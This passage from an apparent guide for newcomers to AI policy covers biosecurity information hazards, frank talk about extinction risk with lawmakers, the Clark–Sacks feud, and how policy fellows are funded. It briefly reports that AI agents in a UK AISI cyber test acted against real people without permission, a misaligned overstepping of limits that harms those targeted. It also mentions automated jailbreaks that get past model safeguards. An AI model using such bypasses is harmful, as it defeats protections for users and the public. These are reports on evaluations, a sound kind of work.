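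The biology findings are mostly comparisons. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. A minister can use that figure, while someone with bad intentions learns little from it except that AI helps. Publishing it is still an attention hazard, but a small one, because the news has covered the same fear for years.

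AISI handles weaknesses in AI safeguards in a similar way. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that testers could get past the protections of every system they examined, and that protection varies between companies. It also says that AISI tracked how long it took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safeguards.

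AISI is more forthcoming about cybersecurity. In 2026 it named the models it had tested and measured how many months open models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. It described an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI probably treats the two fields differently because companies can often repair software within weeks, which nobody can do for a virus.

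Companies describe misuse in general terms. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which people had used its models for research that could support biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) describes one case, in which a researcher outside the United States was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic called the work "clearly dual use", meaning it could help prevent a pandemic or make the virus more dangerous. It banned the accounts but said of the users, "We do not assert that they intended harm." That sentence is a good model for newcomers who write about individuals, because readers could easily take "misuse" as proof that someone intended harm.

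Publishing the cases had a quick benefit. Within hours Céline Gounder, a physician who writes about public health, used them to argue that the law offers no protection if a company chooses not to act. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, also pointed to gaps in the screening of DNA orders and in federal rules on risky research. She could not have made that case if Anthropic had said only that it had dealt with some troubling accounts.

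*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also describes the risk only in general categories. It lists ways AI could lower the expertise needed to use biological software, such as by choosing a tool, fixing errors and interpreting results. That is about as much detail as a policy argument on the subject needs.

Some researchers restrict who can see the details instead of hiding them from everyone. In 2025 the journal *Science* published a study involving Microsoft, which showed that AI-designed versions of dangerous DNA could slip past the checks meant to catch them. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the researchers and the journal withheld some of the data and software. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides who has a legitimate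 reason to see them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the researchers gave the nonprofit an endowment to run the scheme permanently, so that other scientists can repeat and extend the work.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, has proposed similar controls for biological AI software. Its *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) suggests matching access to each tool's risk and gives guidance on checking users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet people who want access to their models' advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

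These schemes need staff and money that a think tank may not have. A newcomer with one sensitive appendix can instead leave it out, say in the paper that she has done so, and offer it to officials or researchers whose identity she can confirm.

### The case for publishing more

Withholding information also keeps it from people who defend against harm. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The journal agreed to publish their findings without the genetic sequence because no antitoxin had yet been developed. Lewis and colleagues point out that this decision severely limited how many laboratories could work on one. Other laboratories eventually received samples and found that existing antitoxins did work, a discovery the secrecy had delayed.

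The opposite worry arose in 2001, when Australian researchers trying to control mice found that a modified mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox, killed vaccinated animals. The Australian government judged publication safer, partly because another team might otherwise make the same change to a more dangerous virus by accident. Some experts also credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues think the bar for disclosure should be higher here than for the toxin, because the worst outcome was a threat to civilisation. They also argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

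That argument is persuasive for smallpox but much weaker for a booking system, where the worst outcome is serious but limited. Most newcomers write about problems more like the booking system, so uncertainty alone shouldn't stop them from publishing, but they should consult a specialist.

Readers also can't check what a writer withholds. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on AI and biological danger and found it new, often speculative and limited in method and transparency. AISI's later tests in real laboratories answer part of this criticism, but outsiders still depend on the tester's account. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise AI companies for publishing reports on new models that often omit basic facts about how the companies tested for chemical and biological dangers. They cite Volkswagen's emissions tests and Merck's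 concealment of data about the drug Vioxx as warnings about safety claims that outsiders can't examine.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop a standard with 28 criteria. A company may leave out dangerous details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Their invented example of a test question blacks out the pathogen, the modification and the laboratory steps, but still shows the kind of task, the length of the answer and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test.

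The proposal answers much of the objection, but, as with embedded evaluators, its value depends on who pays the checker and whether the checker may publish a disagreement. A newcomer can apply the same idea on a small scale by stating in her paper what kind of detail she removed, who has seen it and whether her conclusion depends on it.

Caution can also slow useful science, including the development of medicines. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers proposed a compromise in *Science* that February. They want to keep most biological data open and restrict only a narrow set of new data on pathogens, which legitimate researchers, including those in poorer countries, could still access. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, acknowledged that no framework backed by experts yet identifies which data belong in that set. Until one does, individuals will have to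 judge which data to restrict.

AI may also make withholding less effective. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents that write software could help people build or modify harmful biological tools and so get around existing safeguards. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether leading agents could rebuild such tools from limited information. If they can, a writer who withholds the software but describes the method in detail has protected less than she thinks. This could be a reason to give up on secrecy or to be more careful with descriptions. Being more careful is easy in a policy paper, because officials rarely need the method.

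Bostrom and colleagues raise another objection to their own principle, based on Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right and forget those who did damage. They also suggest that the imaginary vote could include the people affected as well as those who hold the secret, in which case Ellsberg might win. But this makes the principle easier to bend, since someone who wants to publish can usually imagine that the public would agree with her.

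Secrecy also benefits the people who keep secrets. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that in a culture of secrecy "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status", and adds that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. Newcomers can be drawn to secrecy because hinting at something too dangerous to publish makes a junior researcher sound important, and nobody can show that she is wrong. Hinting also has the drawbacks of both publishing and secrecy, since a hostile reader learns that there is something worth finding, while everyone else has nothing to check. She would do better to state the concern in enough detail for a specialist to test it, or to leave it out without mentioning the omission.

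## Speaking in public without losing officials' trust

Most opinions that newcomers hesitate to publish are neither secret nor dangerous. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, or that companies should stop building more powerful systems, can say so without breaking a confidence, but she hesitates because she fears officials will stop taking her seriously.

### The usual advice and the reasons for it

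Mentors tend to say that a newcomer should sound moderate, offer proposals an office could act on, and not open with the risk of extinction. Akash Wasil met congressional staffers in 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He describes the thinking behind this advice in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with a forum user called hath. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, many people in the field believed that anyone who raised extinction with policymakers would look crazy. Wasil isn't sure they were right. He consulted 10 to 20 people before he went to Washington, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go.

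Officials have little time, and many are new to AI. Staffers asked Wasil what a large language model was, so a visitor who opens with machines escaping human control has skipped the basics. Leticia García Martínez briefs British lawmakers for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. She explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that a stranger who says "AI poses an extinction risk" has to prove it on the spot. She instead hands lawmakers a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company chief executives called reducing that risk a global priority, and lets them read the signatories' names.

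Proposals matter because a warning alone doesn't tell an official what to do. One parliamentarian told García Martínez halfway through a briefing that he could go home very aware and still not know what to do. Staffers often asked Wasil for draft legislation, which he didn't have. Almost nobody disputes the advice to bring proposals.

A moderate tone is also meant to protect colleagues. If a newcomer lectures an office about the end of the world, its staff may be slower to meet the next person who works on AI risk. Wasil calls the fear of politically inept newcomers genuine and reasonable, though he thinks it made people in Washington too dismissive of new efforts. Rumours spread that he had acted unilaterally, and he wishes he had first circulated a document explaining his reasoning and listing the people he had consulted and the risks he knew of. A newcomer planning meetings with officials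 could write and circulate such a document in an afternoon.

### The charge that moderation is lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, attacked the advice in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had met many people who thought that progress towards AGI should stop but considered a halt politically impossible. These people argued for milder measures and, without saying anything outright false, kept quiet about their real view so that officials would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour count this as lying, whatever the motive, because it predictably leaves listeners with false beliefs.

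Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They said many people had praised these policies far more loudly than they had admitted to wanting a halt. As a result, those who openly called for a halt looked extreme, and politicians and investors told Leahy and Alfour that theirs was a minority view even among people worried about AI.

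The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "lying". (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good.) The commenter agreed that hiding one's beliefs in this way is misleading and perhaps dishonest, but said that most people wouldn't call it a lie. He also argued that backing a second-best policy isn't dishonest. In his example, someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference elsewhere. Another reader complained that arguing about wording let people avoid the substance, and the commenter answered that loaded terms make the substance harder to discuss.

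The commenter is right about second-best policies, and a newcomer who supports a modest bill does nothing wrong. But his reply doesn't address the collective problem that officials can't learn how common an opinion is if everyone who holds it waits for someone else to speak. It's unclear how often this happens. Leahy and Alfour relied on private conversations and gave no numbers, and outsiders can't check their accusation that people were seeking personal influence.

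Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners copy the speaker's attitude. He says they are more likely to take a concern seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious, serious problem than if she seems ashamed of it. By courage he means saying what one believes, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash.

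In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares adds that people notice when an argument isn't the speaker's real one. A law against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism also wouldn't stop companies from building superintelligence, and there may not be time to ease officials towards the subject over many years.

Soares and a friend tried to test these ideas against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction. After the veto, the friend, who had helped write the bill, thought a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares pointed out that politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance had attacked AI regulation for helping China or entrenching big companies, which suggested they had never seen the bill as being about extinction. Soares admits that he and his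 friend both read the events as support for what they already believed. The companies and investors that fought this bill would probably have opposed a blunter one too, since they understood what SB 1047 would require of them.

### Silence, emphasis and misleading by omission

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for several kinds of behaviour. Suppose a newcomer believes companies should stop training more powerful models, and she is meeting a staffer about a bill that would only require outside testing.

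| Behaviour | What happens in the meeting | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | They discuss the testing section, and the question of a halt never comes up | Yes |
| Emphasis | She spends 25 minutes on testing and mentions at the end that she would go further | Yes |
| Misleading by omission | He says, "So you're happy for companies to carry on if they test?" She replies, "Testing is the key step." | No |
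| Lying | He asks the same question and she says yes | No |

In the third row, everything she says may be true, but she can see that the staffer has misunderstood her and that the misunderstanding matters to his decision. She could correct it by saying, "I support the bill, but personally I think companies should stop until they can control these systems, and my organisation has no position on that." The last clause matters because he probably asked to meet her as the think tank's expert and needs to know which opinions he can attribute to the think tank.

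An employee may have good reasons not to volunteer personal opinions. A civil servant who briefs a minister on testing standards, for example, is there to explain the standards. Leahy and Alfour themselves put most of the responsibility on leaders, funders and a company's first employees, because other people copy them. A first-year fellow who says nothing about a halt misleads few people, but the director of a large institute who stays silent for five years may mislead a whole legislature.

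A newcomer's silence about her doubts also becomes harder to defend once she takes a public position that would mislead people who don't know about them. If she publishes an article calling a company's safety policy adequate, readers will assume she thinks the company can safely continue. If she doesn't, she should say so in the article or not write it.

Being direct doesn't require an extreme opinion. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, or has no idea what number to give, can say that plainly. She would mislead people by sounding either more or less alarmed than she is. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez warns that an advocate who changes her message to suit each party will lose people's trust when they compare notes.

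### Evidence from people who spoke to officials

Most of the evidence comes from advocates describing their own work. García Martínez wrote both of ControlAI's accounts, and lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community, co-wrote an Effective Altruism Forum post assessing the campaign. Soares reported how people responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

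| Account | Whom the advocates approached | Response | Place of extinction in the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| García Martínez | 140 first briefings in the UK from September 2024 to February 2026, of which 126 were with lawmakers and 14 with staff alone | More than 100 lawmakers publicly supported ControlAI's statement | First sentence of the statement |
| lgonza | The same campaign, with more than 160 meetings by May 2026 | 125 lawmakers signed, including about 48.5% of those who met ControlAI before they had signed | First sentence of the statement |
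| Soares | Seven national security professionals | Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time | Title of the book |
| Wasil | Congressional staffers in 50–70 meetings in May and June 2023 | About four strong potential allies and introductions to two members of Congress | Present, but loss of control was rarely the main point |

Of the lawmakers and staff in ControlAI's 140 briefings, 42% came from the House of Commons, 35% from the House of Lords and 22% from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers it had met had signed it. That is good evidence against the prediction, because the signatures are public and a politician risks some embarrassment by signing.

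The statement is less radical than its first sentence suggests. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction a global priority, so a signer need only accept that they said it. It ends by asking the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI argued more directly for prohibiting superintelligence once lawmakers knew the subject. The campaign therefore combined a frank description of the danger with a fairly modest first request, which is consistent with much of the usual advice, and ControlAI says openly that it wants a prohibition.

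We can't tell from the figures whether this worked better than a softer approach, because ControlAI didn't try a milder statement on a similar group of lawmakers. Those who accepted a meeting were probably more interested than those who ignored the email. If lgonza's 48.5% applies to about 160 meetings, roughly 80 of the 125 signed after a briefing, and the other 45 or so signed by email or before their meeting began. García Martínez says that growth sped up after 40 or 50 signatures, when lawmakers began introducing colleagues, and also credits faster AI progress and visible harms such as sexualised deepfakes.

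lgonza did compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, on causes such as climate change and a referendum on EU membership, and ranked it at or near the top for speed. The ranking depends on how one counts. Over the sixteen months lgonza uses, ControlAI gained almost eight supporters a month, slightly more than the 87 MPs the People's Pledge recruited in about a year for its EU referendum campaign. But García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024. Counted from then, ControlAI's rate falls to about six a month, and fewer than 50 of its supporters were MPs. On the other side, the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and broad public support, while ControlAI started with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject. None of the eight campaigns involved AI, so the comparison says little about how frankly to talk about it.

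The assessment isn't very independent either. ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community, supplied some of the data and could comment on the draft. lgonza discloses all this and recommends more funding for ControlAI.

Most of the supporters also have little power over government policy. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings between the AI industry or its allies and the British government from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. In March 2026 a group of MPs put forward a proposal, drafted with ControlAI's help, for emergency powers to shut down AI systems, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote.

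Soares's result with national security professionals is striking, but the sample is tiny, and he gives the number from memory because the team's table of whom it had approached "quickly devolved into chaos". The national security endorsers he names are mostly former officials, who no longer have to defend a vote or keep a job in government. Several members of Congress praised the book privately, but none had endorsed it publicly when Soares wrote, and most elected officials he approached declined to comment. John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that the current path of AI would lead to extinction but still recommended the book's proposals for serious consideration. His response suggests that an official can disagree with a blunt claim without dismissing the person making it.

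People often cite Wasil's meetings as evidence that Congress will listen to warnings about extinction, but he didn't fully test that. He described his subject as global security risks, cited the CAIS statement once it was out, and placed loss of control in a longer list of dangers. Looking back, he would emphasise loss of control more. Staffers were more open than he expected, and a few sent him their offices' drafts. He warns that staffers are supposed to be kind and won't tell a visitor that he has wasted their time. A commenter who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018 was more sceptical and argued that the least powerful offices are the easiest to get into and that their staff are skilled at making visitors feel heard.

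García Martínez recommends judging meetings by introductions, shared drafts and public signatures, which are better signs of interest than compliments. A newcomer could log each meeting and note whether the office did anything afterwards.

All of these writers also wanted something from their readers. Soares asked them to preorder his book, Wasil recommended donating to a new advocacy group run by a friend, and García Martínez asked them to contact their lawmakers. Like other advice from people who kept their access, theirs does not include the experience of people whose frankness ended a relationship with an office.

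These accounts suggest that since 2023, officials in Britain and the United States have tolerated frank talk about extinction better than many mentors expected, at least from organisations whose position is already public. It is still unknown whether frankness produces better laws than moderation. For newcomers, the approach best supported by this evidence is to attribute expert warnings to the experts, state their own opinion honestly when it matters, and bring a practical request.

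### Jack Clark's essay and the White House

Officials sometimes punish frank speech, and the most prominent recent example involves Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy at the time. In October 2025 he published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who turns on the light and finds that the shapes in the dark are alive, called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said that he was "deeply afraid". His practical proposals were milder. He wanted companies to listen to the public's worries and publish more data about jobs, mental health and the behaviour of their models.

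The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

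According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Sacks later said the real issue was Anthropic's attempt to regulate AI through Democratic states such as California. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation and had backed SB 53, California's AI transparency law. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published a long statement that listed the company's work with the administration and said it shared Trump's goals.

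Relations then got worse, with a partial recovery in between:

- **December 2025.** Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about a missile attack on the United States outraged Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*.
- **February 2026.** Amodei refused to remove safeguards that stopped the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) describes as a designation usually kept for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March.
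- **June 2026.** The government imposed export controls after Amazon reported that users might get around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source familiar with the administration's thinking says that the two sides "just speak in different languages". By July 1 the government had lifted the controls, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*.
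- **September 2026.** Trump's allies tried to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*.

Clark's essay clearly prompted Sacks's first post, but its contribution to the rest is much less clear. Three days after the attack, Albergotti (2025) wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that an existing "cold war" had become public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions an earlier source of friction, Anthropic's objections to the administration's plans to use its technology for surveillance. The disputes over state laws, military use and safeguards would probably have happened even if Clark had never given the talk. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the export controls.

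Clark himself seems to have suffered little harm. In April 2026 he was still speaking publicly for Anthropic about its talks with the administration, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*. He had also decided that speaking frankly was worth the risk, since the essay urged people in the field to tell far more of the public what worried them. A junior employee whose post drew the same reply from the White House might not have had a co-founder's job security or a chief executive willing to defend the company's position in public.

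Sacks attacked Clark's motives more than his claims, which was easy because Anthropic sells the technology Clark described as frightening. 404 Media, which had little sympathy for Sacks, also called Clark's essay self-serving, while Albergotti judged Clark and Amodei sincere. A newcomer at a nonprofit is less likely to be accused of advertising a product, though opponents may ask who funds her. Clark's moderate proposals didn't protect him, and a calmer essay might not have either while Anthropic was supporting state laws that the White House opposed.

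### Old posts, pseudonyms and open letters

Employers and officials can also read what a newcomer wrote before she worked in policy. Many people learn about AI risk on public forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where members often test half-formed ideas. Regulars may recognize a comment such as "maybe we should just ban all GPUs" as a joke, but a committee staffer who finds it five years later will read it out of context.

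Before applying for a job, a newcomer can search for her name, old usernames and email addresses, and sort what she finds:

- **Confidential or private.** Remove it, and tell the person whose information it was.
- **Cruel or false.** Correct it, and apologise if it concerned a real person.
- **Out of date.** Leave it and add a dated note, such as "I wrote this in 2021 and now think the risk is lower."
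- **Unfashionable but still her view.** Leave it and be ready to explain it.

Deleting old posts in bulk is usually a mistake. Copies survive in archives and screenshots, and an applicant who wipes ten years of posts the week before an interview may look as though she is hiding something worse. People change their minds, and most interviewers will accept a short explanation of an old post.

Security clearances probably cause more worry than they should. A 2016 directive lets US investigators collect public social media posts about an applicant, but bars them from asking for her passwords or making her log in to a private account. The government's published guidelines don't list worrying about AI, or wanting to regulate it, as a reason to refuse a clearance. Old posts about illegal drugs or foreign ties matter far more. The application form also asks about other names the applicant has used.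 Someone unsure whether a forum username counts should ask the security office, because deliberately giving a false answer is a crime and may do more damage than anything she posted.

A member of Congress, however, can turn down an applicant because her old posts mock the member's party, and a president's staff can do the same with candidates for political appointments. A newcomer who wants one of these political jobs has good reason to avoid insulting politicians online, but much less reason to hide her analysis of a bill.

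Some career advice recommends pseudonyms, but they are poor protection for writing that would be disastrous under a real name. People give themselves away by reusing a username, mentioning a former employer or repeating a favourite phrase, and a court can order a website to disclose the information it holds about a user. A sensible rule is to write under a pseudonym only what one could bear to have linked to one's name. A pseudonym also doesn't release anyone from a nondisclosure agreement or a promise to an official.

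Readers also can't easily judge an anonymous writer's expertise or interests. lgonza partly addressed this by naming Torchbearer Community and describing its ties to ControlAI. A newcomer who writes about her own field under a pseudonym should also disclose relevant ties, for example by stating that she works for a group that supports the bill. She should never use a second account to praise her employer or attack its critics. Whether to be open about belonging to effective altruism raises questions beyond what she has posted.

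Signing an open letter, such as *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), takes a few seconds and creates a permanent record. A signer can't edit the text, and readers will usually assume that she agrees with all of it. Others may then use her name as evidence in meetings she never hears about, as García Martínez does with the signatories of the 2023 statement. Wasil, who helped draft that one-sentence statement, had doubted that an open letter would achieve much, but later thought his contribution had done far more good than most of his work.

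Before signing an open letter, a newcomer should read the final version, find out who organised it, and ask whether her employer's name will appear and whether she can withdraw. Any affiliations listed should be marked as for identification only. US executive-branch staff must also avoid using their official titles in a way that suggests the government endorses the letter.

A junior researcher's signature adds little weight to a public letter that famous people have already signed, so a newcomer who wants to work for a wide range of politicians can reasonably decline. But if every junior researcher declines, officials will think that only famous people are worried. She should sign if she agrees with the text and would be comfortable explaining it in a job interview, not just because her friends have signed.

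### A check before publication

A mentor can quickly check anything a newcomer plans to publish, from an opinion piece to a social media post. For example, a draft might contain this sentence: "AI bosses admit that their products will probably kill us all, but the committee chair is blocking the testing bill because tech donors told him to."

1. **Is it true?** Several company heads signed a statement calling the risk of extinction a global priority. They didn't say in it that extinction was probable, and the newcomer doesn't know why the chair hasn't acted.
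2. **Is it sourced?** She can link to the statement and to the committee's public calendar. Donation records would show who gave money to the chair, but not that it changed his mind.
3. **Is it within her expertise?** She works on testing, so she can explain which dangers the bill's tests would catch. For the size of the extinction risk, she should cite people who study it and say that they disagree.
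4. **Has her employer cleared it?** Her manager should know about it before the chair's office calls. They should agree whether she is writing for the organisation or for herself, and whether it draws on anything she learned in confidence. Dangerous technical detail needs a separate review.
5. **Could she defend it if an opponent read it aloud?** She can imagine the chair reading the sentence to her at a hearing and asking for her evidence about his donors.

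The sentence fails all five tests, mostly because of the claim about motive. A better version would be: "The heads of several leading AI companies have signed a statement calling extinction from AI a global priority. The committee chair has not scheduled a vote on the testing bill, and he should explain why." If she believes companies should stop building more powerful models, she can add that as her own opinion. This version is still pointed, and the chair may dislike it, but he would have trouble showing it was unfair.

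The fifth test is the easiest to misuse. A mentor who cuts every line that an opponent could mock will cut almost everything about extinction. Sacks also showed that a determined opponent can attack the writer's motives whatever the text says. A newcomer should be able to give reasons for each sentence, even to someone who will never accept them. If a sentence passes all five tests and the mentor still wants it removed, the mentor should say what harm it would do and to whom, not just that it might look bad.

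## Disclosing who pays for the work

Many newcomers to AI policy are paid indirectly by a donor they have never met. The donor gives to a foundation, which funds the nonprofit that pays their salary. A fellow in a Senate office may have to research where her pay comes from, and people in the field disagree about whether she should then tell those she advises.

### How the money reaches policy jobs

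Safety-focused funders are donors that pay for work on severe risks from AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, including during most of the events described below.

Much of the money goes to think tanks as grants. Bordelon (2023) reported in the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. In the spring of 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND, a large research organisation, $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. A junior researcher whose salary comes from such a grant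 is an ordinary employee of the think tank and may never deal with the donor.

Fellowships pay people to work at other organisations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that grew out of an Open Philanthropy programme in 2022, gives technical people about ten weeks of part-time training and helps them find a place at a think tank, federal agency or congressional office. It then pays them for a year or two of full-time work there, so the host gets a full-time specialist without paying a salary. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) gives the base salary as $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for recent graduates.

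Federal agencies can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. A university, a state government or an eligible nonprofit lends an employee, usually for up to two years, and negotiates with the agency over whether it will reimburse all, part or none of the salary. So knowing that someone is "on an IPA" isn't enough to know who is paying them. The Act covers executive agencies and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress. It doesn't cover House and Senate offices, though news reports often say it does. Fellows in those offices work under each chamber's own ethics rules.

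Staff on loan to federal agencies must follow federal conflict-of-interest law. For example, a researcher on loan from a think tank can't work on a grant to that think tank. But the law doesn't generally cover the interests of the think tank's donors. Agencies also don't have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office, so there is no complete public list. Such loans are ordinary. The National Science Foundation alone once asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 of these positions.

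### Politico's report on Horizon

In October 2023 Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers.

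Bordelon linked these placements to the funder's other interests. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy work, sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, saw signs of an attempt to hide the programme's backers and called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

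The article did not accuse any individual fellow of breaking a rule. Most of the fellows were newcomers to policy, though many had several years of technical experience.

Much of this was already public. In 2021 Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum and named Congress and the executive branch as possible hosts. The following year, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, a page for applicants, listed the stipends and said that congressional fellows would help draft legislation. Horizon's website showed where fellows worked, and Bordelon used it as a source. His contribution was to put the placements, grants and company ties together. A legislative aide who met a fellow at a hearing would not have read the application page and probably wouldn't have known who paid the fellow.

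Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme didn't pursue particular policy goals, direct fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had taken no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organisation. He called it misguided to think the group or its grantees were after money. Two Senate offices said their senators decided policy, and Senator Heinrich's added that its fellow always worked under senior aides. Senator Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI.

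The statements about screening are hard to reconcile with the early advertisements. The 2021 announcement said the programme was looking for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". (Longtermists give great weight to effects on the far future.) In Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, a public question session, the organisers said they were particularly excited to support fellows who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of technologies such as AI. The Technology Policy Fellowship account posted the application questions, one of which asked how the applicant's plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

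By August 2022 the wording was softer. According to a document Bordelon found, the programme would consider people who shared the funder's interests but didn't expect any particular worldview. By the time of his article, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included that language. Zwetsloot may therefore have described Horizon accurately as of 2023, but the first fellows had applied on different terms. Still, people can be interested in long-term risks without believing that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the 2021 announcement also asked for people who could work with those they disagreed with.

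The article also reports that in April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, emailed a proposal for licensing AI developers to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he had asked because the text wasn't final. Readers saw his request alongside the news that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $5 million for AI research that same month. A newcomer who circulates an unfinished proposal can write "draft, please don't cite" at the top and name her funder underneath, so that if the email leaks, readers will see that she didn't hide the connection.

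### How the story changed as others repeated it

Four days after Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Bordelon had quoted a critic who called the arrangement "all kind of hidden", but he hadn't described it as covert himself. In March 2024 a New York Post headline described effective altruism as "secretly placing followers" at the heart of the White House.

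Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited both Politico and the Post in a July 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation, one of four agencies he questioned about staff paid by outside funders. The letter says that "large AI technology companies are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), but the payers it identifies are two wealthy individuals with ties to the industry, Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. The committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, also made the claim about companies in its headline.

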